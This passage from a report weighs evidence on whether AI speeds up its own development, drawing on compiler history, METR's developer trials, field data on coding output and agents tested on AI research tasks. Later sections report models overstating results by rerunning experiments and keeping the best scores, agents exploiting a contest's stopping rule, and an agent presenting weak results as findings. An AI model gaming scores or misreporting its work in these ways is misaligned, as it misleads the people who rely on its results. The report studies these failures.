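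Comparing old and new versions of the same compiler avoids both problems but creates others. Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) concludes that 25 years of standard timings for gcc are not useful for judging its progress. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a programmer's comparison of versions of the compiler LLVM, notes that it isn't clear which code or compiler settings to compare.

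The choice can matter a lot. On one benchmark, 17 years of work on the language Racket made the same program run almost 16 times as fast, doubling its speed about every four years. A young compiler probably has more easy improvements left than a mature one, so this rate can't be generalized to all compilers. Proebsting's figure is best treated as a rough average for mature compilers.

### Brooks and the work that tools leave behind

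Compilers have helped programmers far more by letting them write in convenient languages than by making programs faster. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, reported that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He thought the largest such gains had already been made.

Brooks divided programming into two kinds of work. The essential work is deciding exactly what a program should do and designing its concepts so that they fit together. The accidental work, by which he meant incidental, is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a real machine. Past breakthroughs had reduced the accidental work. If it makes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it completely multiplies productivity by

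1 / (1 − a)

Removing all the accidental work gives at most a twofold gain if that work is half of the total, and at most a fourfold gain if it is three quarters. A tenfold gain requires a share of at least nine tenths. The same arithmetic applies to bottlenecks in research, where even perfect machines can't speed up the tasks they don't do.

Brooks didn't believe that accidental work made up anywhere near nine tenths of the total. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years, though he expected many developments together to achieve it. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), he guessed that accidental work was down to half of the total or less, but stressed that this was only his opinion. By then he thought even his forecast for all developments combined looked too optimistic. The experts he consulted spoke of threefold or fivefold gains from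 particular methods and tools.

The computer scientist David Harel objected that the same argument would have been absurd in 1952, just before decades of large improvements. Brooks replied that nobody in 1952 could have thought accidental work a minor part of programming. This is a reasonable answer, but it holds only if people can recognise accidental work.

Dan Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* argues that some tasks involve so much accidental work that nobody considers attempting them, so estimates of accidental work leave them out. Luu describes a routine query he ran that used about a year's worth of processor time and finished in minutes. In 1986, storing that much data about a company's software would have seemed absurd. He thinks essential work made up less than 1 percent of the task.

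Luu also cites Windows 2000, which Microsoft built with about 5,000 people. The tools for combining their changes were so poor that the team could merge at most about 100 a day. Luu estimates that better tools and faster machines could still have brought a tenfold speed-up, a decade after Brooks had dismissed most such gains.

The 1986 prediction concerned a single development within ten years. Luu's improvements came from many tools over several decades, and he picked the tasks himself, so these examples don't refute it. They do undermine the idea that a guess about how much of today's work is accidental sets a lasting limit on productivity gains. When a tool makes one kind of project easy, people take on larger projects, which bring accidental work of their own. If half the work were accidental each time, a round of tools that removed all of it would double productivity, and two rounds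 would raise it fourfold.

*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that AI reduces accidental work such as routine code and documentation but leaves essential work such as understanding users' needs and keeping a program modular. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) adds that people must spend some of the time saved on checking and maintaining what the AI wrote.

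That may be a fair description of AI coding assistants so far, but it doesn't follow from Brooks's argument. He called work essential if no better notation could remove it, which doesn't mean that only people can do it. A compiler can't decide what a program should do, so it can reduce only the accidental share of the work. An AI system that made such decisions well would not face this limit. Brooks expected little from AI, but he was writing about rule-based programs that had to get their knowledge from human experts.

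### Do programs get harder to change?

Software also lets researchers check whether a single technology grows more complex as people improve it. In 1974 the computer scientist Manny Lehman proposed as laws that a program in use has to keep changing, and that its disorder increases with time unless people work to prevent it. Later versions of the second law refer to complexity instead of disorder. If that law holds, programmers have to spend part of their effort just keeping the program as easy to change as it was.

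*The evolution of the laws of software evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed about 40 years of research and found that the validity of Lehman's laws was still in dispute. For *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen followed nine open-source projects through 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. Of the eight laws Lehman had proposed by then, they could confirm only that programs keep changing and keep growing.

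*Analyzing the Evolution of Javascript Applications* (2019) covered more than 7,500 releases and found that the programs kept growing while their complexity stayed about the same. Web applications written in PHP didn't become steadily more complex either.

None of this directly contradicts Lehman, because his law allows for work that keeps complexity from rising. The Mozilla web browser became less complex after its developers restructured it. To test the law, researchers would have to measure how much effort goes into such work, since complexity could stay flat in two programs even if one team spends 5 percent of its time tidying the code and the other spends half.

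A common measure of complexity in these studies counts the possible paths through a piece of code, which is a poor guide to how many other parts a change affects. Still, the studies follow successive versions of the same products over long periods, which the earlier comparisons between technologies did not. They suggest that growth doesn't inevitably make a program more complex, at least by the usual measures.

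### Selected successes and mixed causes

In all these histories, several things changed at once. Around 1900, for example, a new kind of steel let cutting tools work several times as fast as before. The steel came from research on metals, and toolmakers then built stronger machines to take advantage of it. The faster cutting was therefore only partly due to machine tools improving themselves, and there is no obvious way to determine how much.

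There is also no comparison group of chipmakers that kept drawing layouts by hand. The 2009 edition of the ITRS includes a table of productivity gains from individual design tools, but the companies that adopted a new tool were also buying faster computers, reusing more blocks and training their engineers, which may account for some of the gains. The chip-placement tests avoid this problem by running rival methods on identical designs, but they cover only one step of chip design.

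The choice of cases also matters, because historians mostly write about tools that succeeded. Machine tools, chips and compilers are famous because they improved so much. In 1986 Brooks listed other candidates for improving programming, including expert systems to advise programmers and languages made of diagrams. Neither of these transformed programming. Blacksmiths also used hammers to forge new hammers for thousands of years, with no sign that hammers improved at an increasing rate.

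## Trials and field data: programmers working with AI

Researchers can fairly test how AI affects programmers' work, because the same person can do some tasks with AI and others without it. They can't rerun the history of chip design without design software to measure that software's effect.

Usage figures are a poor substitute for trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heilman and colleagues on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. In the weeks when they used AI most, the engineers produced about 40 percent more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes that colleagues usually check before they are added to the shared code). AI may have caused the increase, but an engineer with a lot to do also has more reason to use AI, and might have produced as much that week without it.

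In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which people or tasks get AI. Busy weeks, skilled programmers and easy tasks are then split about equally between the groups with and without AI, so with enough tasks, any clear difference in results is probably due to AI.

The first such trials tested GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as a programmer typed. Peng and colleagues (2023) reported that it made programmers 56 percent faster, and Cui and colleagues found a productivity gain of about 26 percent in three field experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that Peng's task, a very basic web server, was unlike most programming and probably resembled code in the model's training data. They also distrust field experiments that count output, because a programmer with AI may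 write wordier code or split one change into two.

### METR's trial of 2025

Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR designed their trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on their own projects for an average of five years.

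Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, wordier code couldn't count as extra output. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

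The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The table compares this result with what people expected.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 120 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39 percent less | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38 percent less | 74 minutes |
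| Developers' forecast | 24 percent less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20 percent less | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19 percent more | 143 minutes |

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long their tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it.

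The programmers also wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI. Measuring productivity in lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

Screen recordings show that developers working with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for results and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked much of what they knew because nobody had written it down.

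Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results suggest that inexperience with the tools does not explain the slowdown, but the groups compared are too small for firm conclusions.

The trial is good evidence about experts using early-2025 AI on large, mature projects. It provides little evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a lot. They also expected that more reliable AI could speed up even these experts.

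### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

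By then it had become hard to find developers willing to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 6 hours out of 40, or 15 percent. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

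Other problems made the estimates even less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, but calls the data very weak evidence of how large that gain is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, saying the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The confidence intervals alone don't support this claim, which depends on the missing tasks and on what developers told METR.

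Some developers who refused to work without AI in the second trial may have cared about comfort as much as speed. In the first trial, some developers said that AI made their work less tiring, and many kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down. Still, when a developer expects a task to take twenty hours without AI instead of two with it, at least part of that difference is probably real.

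### What programmers say about their own gains

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed. Three differently worded questions about the value of the work got median answers of a 1.4-fold to twofold gain.

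Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on core work, which AI does not speed up, and 20 hours on data displays that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, a threefold gain in speed. If the displays are worth only as much as 30 hours of core work, the week's output is worth 50 hours of core work instead of 40, a gain in value of a quarter. The gain in value is a closer measure of how much AI contributes to a technology's progress.

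The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how far to trust such answers. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time to 80 percent of what it would have been, but their time had risen to 119 percent. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. As an illustration, the same error would turn the survey's threefold gain in speed into a twofold one, and its gains in value into between a 6 percent loss and a 34 percent gain. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for other people and newer tools.

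Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to what the trial's developers believed at about that time. They may have been right about their own work, which was often quite different from the work in the trial, but a confident memory of a gain isn't good evidence that the gain was real.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

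The trend in these estimates may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. Respondents put their gain in value at 2 times in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. If they exaggerated by the same factor for both dates, both figures are too high but the increase is real.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The officer and his colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of finished work, which don't depend on anyone's impressions. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

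Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate how much output would have changed anyway. For example, if an adopter's output rises by 50 percent while these coworkers' output rises by 20 percent, the estimated gain from AI is 25 percent (1.5 divided by 1.2).

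Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, against 42 percent in the baseline model. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

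People may also game a public target. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth. The METR trial is a reason for caution, since its developers wrote more lines for the same tasks when they had AI.

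Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's results on mature projects and may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

### Review becomes the scarce step

The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had to handle about twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI as well:

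| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A written human comment in review | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for each request's size and author.

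The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise with less human review, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports less reassuring data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. Both sets of data may be right, since the first comes from one well-funded company that may not be typical.

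Automated tests can do only part of a reviewer's job. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests. A fix can work and still be badly documented or fit poorly with the rest of the program. Reworking it uses up some of the time saved in writing it.

### From lines of code to releases

Merged code still has to become a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through each stage of production. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately.

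They studied autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises, and autonomous agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
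| Lines of code changed | +228 percent | +741 percent | +658 percent | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36 percent | +109 percent | +34 percent | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11 percent | +65 percent | +72 percent | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14 percent | +26 percent | +14 percent | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10 percent | +20 percent | not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column gives the much-quoted result that 180 percent more coding activity led to only 30 percent more releases. These totals combine effects from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so no single group went through the whole increase. The gain in releases also varied by tool, from 29 percent among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close to zero among users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

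People often adopt a new tool just as they begin an intense stretch of work, which could inflate all these figures. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Docker adopters' commits rose by a lasting 23 percent, far less than the 109 percent for interactive agents. The estimate for autocomplete is also close to the 26 percent in Cui's field experiments.

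Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra review. The estimates fit a value of 0.25, which implies tighter bottlenecks than the 0.5 in Benjamin Jones's main example for research.

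If human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the next stage's output by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which that output would initially rise with 1 percent more code. With θ = 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 percent. The formula leaves out the time developers would shift from writing code to reviewing it, so the real limit is higher.

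### Bottleneck, delay or padding

Releases may also have risen less than commits because programs take time to finish. But a constant delay would only postpone the increase. If commits double in January and code takes three months to reach users, releases should double in April. Commits by users of interactive agents had settled at a higher level about five weeks after adoption, yet releases were only 20 percent higher after 21 to 30 weeks.

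Delay probably accounts for some of the gap. Releases increased gradually, and a project that publishes one version a year may show no increase within 30 weeks. But a delay that keeps growing is a sign of a bottleneck. At He and colleagues' company, the wait for a substantive human review never returned to its earlier length.

Some of the extra activity may also be padding, because coding agents tend to write wordier code. This inflates the line count most, so the drop from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits is weak evidence of bottlenecks. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is better evidence, though an agent that commits in smaller steps would inflate the commit count too. Counting releases can also hide progress, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The estimate of 0.25 comes from the same counts and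 has the same weaknesses.

Demirer and colleagues therefore checked whether people were using more new software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't include software that companies write for themselves.

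### From faster programming to better AI

None of these studies measured how fast AI tools themselves improve, and a gain in coding speed does not guarantee that they will improve any faster. If writing code takes 30 percent of the work on a new AI system and becomes three times as fast, the whole project takes 20 percent less time. Brooks applied the same arithmetic to programming tools. The time saved is smaller if the extra code slows down review, and there is none if developers misjudge where AI helps, as those in METR's first trial did.

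The gain in coding speed doesn't limit how much AI can speed up its own development either. An AI that suggested a training method needing half the compute could advance the technology more than a large gain in programming speed would. AI can also take over the step that holds up the others, as it partly did with review at the company that doubled its output. Some bottlenecks in the app stores don't apply when developers build a tool for their own work, because they don't have to wait for customers to discover it.

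It also matters whether AI's help grows because people learn to use it or because the AI gets better. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits shrank at first, levelled off, and rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. They attribute the growing effect of agents mainly to better models. Early adopters of autocomplete saw no such rise, and the model behind it did not change during the study. That supports their explanation, though autocomplete also takes less learning to use than agents do.

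He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. A made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Gains from practice would level off once developers had mastered the tools, but gains from better models could continue with each new version. Self-assistance can keep offsetting the rising difficulty of improvement only if those gains from better models do continue.

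## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

Faster programming speeds up AI development only to the extent that programming limits its pace. A more direct way to judge AI's contribution is to give it an AI research task and see how far it gets by itself. AI does far better on the easiest of these tasks, which involve improving a single number such as a program's running time, than on the hardest, which require writing a publishable paper.

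### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

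The factor of 52 depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. If 98 of every 100 minutes are waste, removing the waste makes the code 50 times as fast. If engineers have already cut the waste to 10 of every 100 minutes, removing the rest makes the code only 11 percent faster. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code.

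Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) worked on code that Google uses. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23 percent and cut total training time by 1 percent.

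Gemini thus helped to speed up its own training. But judging by the two figures, the improved code took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also cites a better method of scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. Both savings are one-off, and Google itself reported the figures for them.

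### What a dollar of agent effort buys

A fairer test starts from code that people have already worked hard to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight graphics processors as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR (2026) used the contest to measure what it calls an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve a larger improvement than the person on budgets below the horizon and a smaller one on budgets above it.

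To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two frequent contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and together produced a 9.8 percent speed-up. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind other records, and settled on 16 hours of work per percent of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure is rough, partly because it leaves out research that the contributors borrowed from others.

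The cost of cutting training time by a further 1 percent hardly changed as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This would put β near zero in the Jones equation, meaning that improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's first months, when contributors mostly imported existing techniques, each 1 percent cut had cost only about $200.

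METR then set six AI models to work on the record of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 for its own running costs and experiments. METR reran the results many times because random variation can make useless changes look like improvements. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing, while GPT-5.5 had gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The expenditure horizons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were $2,300 and $3,300, and the larger amount would pay for 22 hours of a contributor's time.

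METR also calculated the horizons for a lower and a higher human cost. At the horizon, the agent has by definition made as much progress as a person would, so dividing the horizon by the human cost per percent gives the agent's speed-up at that point.

| Assumed human cost per 1 percent | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
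| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1 percent | $160 | 0.2 percent |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3 percent | $2,300 | 0.9 percent |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4 percent | $9,400 | 0.9 percent |

GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing as spending rose from $2,300 to $9,400. At $2,500 per percent, people would have gained almost 3 percent for the same additional money. The agents' experiments were probably wasteful, and they made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks cheaper experiments would mainly bring the same gains sooner, without raising the maximum gain.

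The contest's maintainer judged that changes accounting for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up, and half of GPT-5.5's, were fit to merge. Some of the other changes exploited the fact that a run ends at a set target, for instance by freezing part of the model just before it got there. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models.

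Human contributors also tinker with settings. METR (2026) had earlier classified 77 of the contest's records by originality. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none of those four contained a deep idea, but four randomly chosen recent human records would have looked much the same. One of the agents also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

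### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses agents to improve that program:

1. Start an archive with a single coding agent.
2. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores but leaving the others a chance.
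3. Have it examine a record of its own failures and rewrite its program to avoid them.
4. Test the new version on coding benchmarks.
5. If it works, add it to the archive with its score, and return to step 2.

The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that brings no gain at first can lead to a better design later. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The changes the agents made to themselves included better tools for editing files.

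Getting better at editing code helps the program with its next rewrite, so this is a feedback loop, but the underlying AI model stayed the same throughout. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process didn't change either. A better program can get more out of a model, but the gains should level off as it nears the limit of what the model can do. Newer models have since scored close to the maximum on SWE-bench, far above what these rewrites achieved.

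AIDE², a successor from 2026, applies the idea to research. Its outer loop changes the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, then tests the changes on separate benchmarks to reduce the risk of keeping those that help with only one set of problems. It too leaves the model unchanged, so it would run into the same limit unless someone also improved the model.

### The apple-picking model

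Cunningham and Shetty offer a general explanation of why gains from agents might run out. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the low apples, while a person picks slowly and can reach them all. Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. After spending x_A on the agent and x_H on people, the share of apples left is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

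where r_A and r_H are the rates at which the agent and people find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person. With suitable values for the two rates, each picks the following share when working alone:

| Money spent | Agent | Person |
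|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| $3,400 | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| $10,000 | 30 percent | 63 percent |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,400, but a laboratory should switch from the agent to people after about $1,350, when a further dollar would buy equal progress from either, because the agent's last apples are expensive. By then the agent has picked 22 percent of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 in human labour. A second copy of the agent would add little, because the first has already taken most of the apples the agent can reach.

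In this model, an agent brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. A better agent reaches higher and brings another jump. Self-improvement sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the current agent's reach. As with Burtsev's threshold, each gain in reach must lead to a larger gain in the next generation. Otherwise the jumps shrink and eventually stop unless people keep contributing.

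The NanoGPT runs fit this pattern fairly well. The older agents gained nothing, the newer ones gained something, and GPT-5.5's gains then levelled off, as they would if it had run out of easy improvements. The human cost of each percent of improvement was also steady, as the model assumes. But METR found that the newer models' gains rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. An agent that improved this way would also eventually fall behind people, even with no hard limit on what it could find. A much more expensive run, or a second agent starting from the first one's result, would help to show whether such a limit exists.

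It is also unclear how much improvement agents can achieve. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that the improvements agents could make in March 2026 were equivalent to about a week of professional work, and in another passage to around a month. The NanoGPT result for Opus 4.8, a newer model, is equivalent to about half a week. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out people working with agents and the chance that a human discovery allows agents to make new improvements.

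### Inventing a method

AI agents did much better in an experiment at Anthropic than they did on NanoGPT. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model gets 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent closes half the gap.

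Anthropic reported that two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, the researchers' week would have cost about $12,000, so the agents did far better for a broadly similar sum. People might have overtaken the agents on a larger budget, but no one tested that. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

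Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can match an invention it has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used SDPO as the invention to match. SDPO is a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol no internet access and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, and asked each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

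Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the part of the method that counted achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, and even this seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. They acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. If luck typically moves a score by one point in either direction, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Anyone using these agents for research would have to check every result.

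Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 its text. None of the three matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the only problem. The test covers a single invention, so 15 percent is a poor guide to other problems. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Whole research projects

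In a full research project, the agent also has to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. Developers have tested this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is a weak test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, at least one of ten such papers will be accepted 89 percent of the time.

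Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to share their research questions and grade the papers an AI agent wrote about them. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days per project, $3,000 for running costs, and access to graphics processors and the open internet. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

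The agent started with ideas similar to the researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the disappointing results as findings. In both projects it had dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It also asked other AI systems to review its drafts. They never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections the researchers later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

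More money would probably not have helped, as the agent left over half of its budget for running costs unspent. The low marks may partly reflect bias, because the reviewers had their own answers to the questions and knew an AI had written the papers. But one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, which suggests the reviewers weren't rejecting everything unlike their own work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

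Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but other tests had similar results. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found that models from 2025 were impatient and managed resources poorly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's work in November 2026. None of them, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for employees.

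### Public records of discovery

If AI were already making discoveries much faster, public records should show it, whatever the tests say. METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in three fields:

- **Security flaws in software.** Discoveries rose sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL reported 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI.
- **Mathematics.** Progress probably sped up, but it is hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics doubled between January and July, though a count of papers says little about their value. AI helped to solve three problems from well-known older lists.
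- **Optimisation.** None of seven series showed a clear acceleration. They include NanoGPT, a chess program and a commercial solver for planning problems.

Optimisation is the field closest to AI research, so the lack of acceleration there is puzzling. TTT-Discover, a method that further trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve, had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems its developers reported trying.

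One possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that few people had searched old software for flaws, so many easy ones were left, while contestants had been working on NanoGPT for almost two years. If so, agents should find security flaws more slowly once they have cleared the backlog, unless better agents keep arriving. METR suggests other explanations, including heavier spending on the search for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them.

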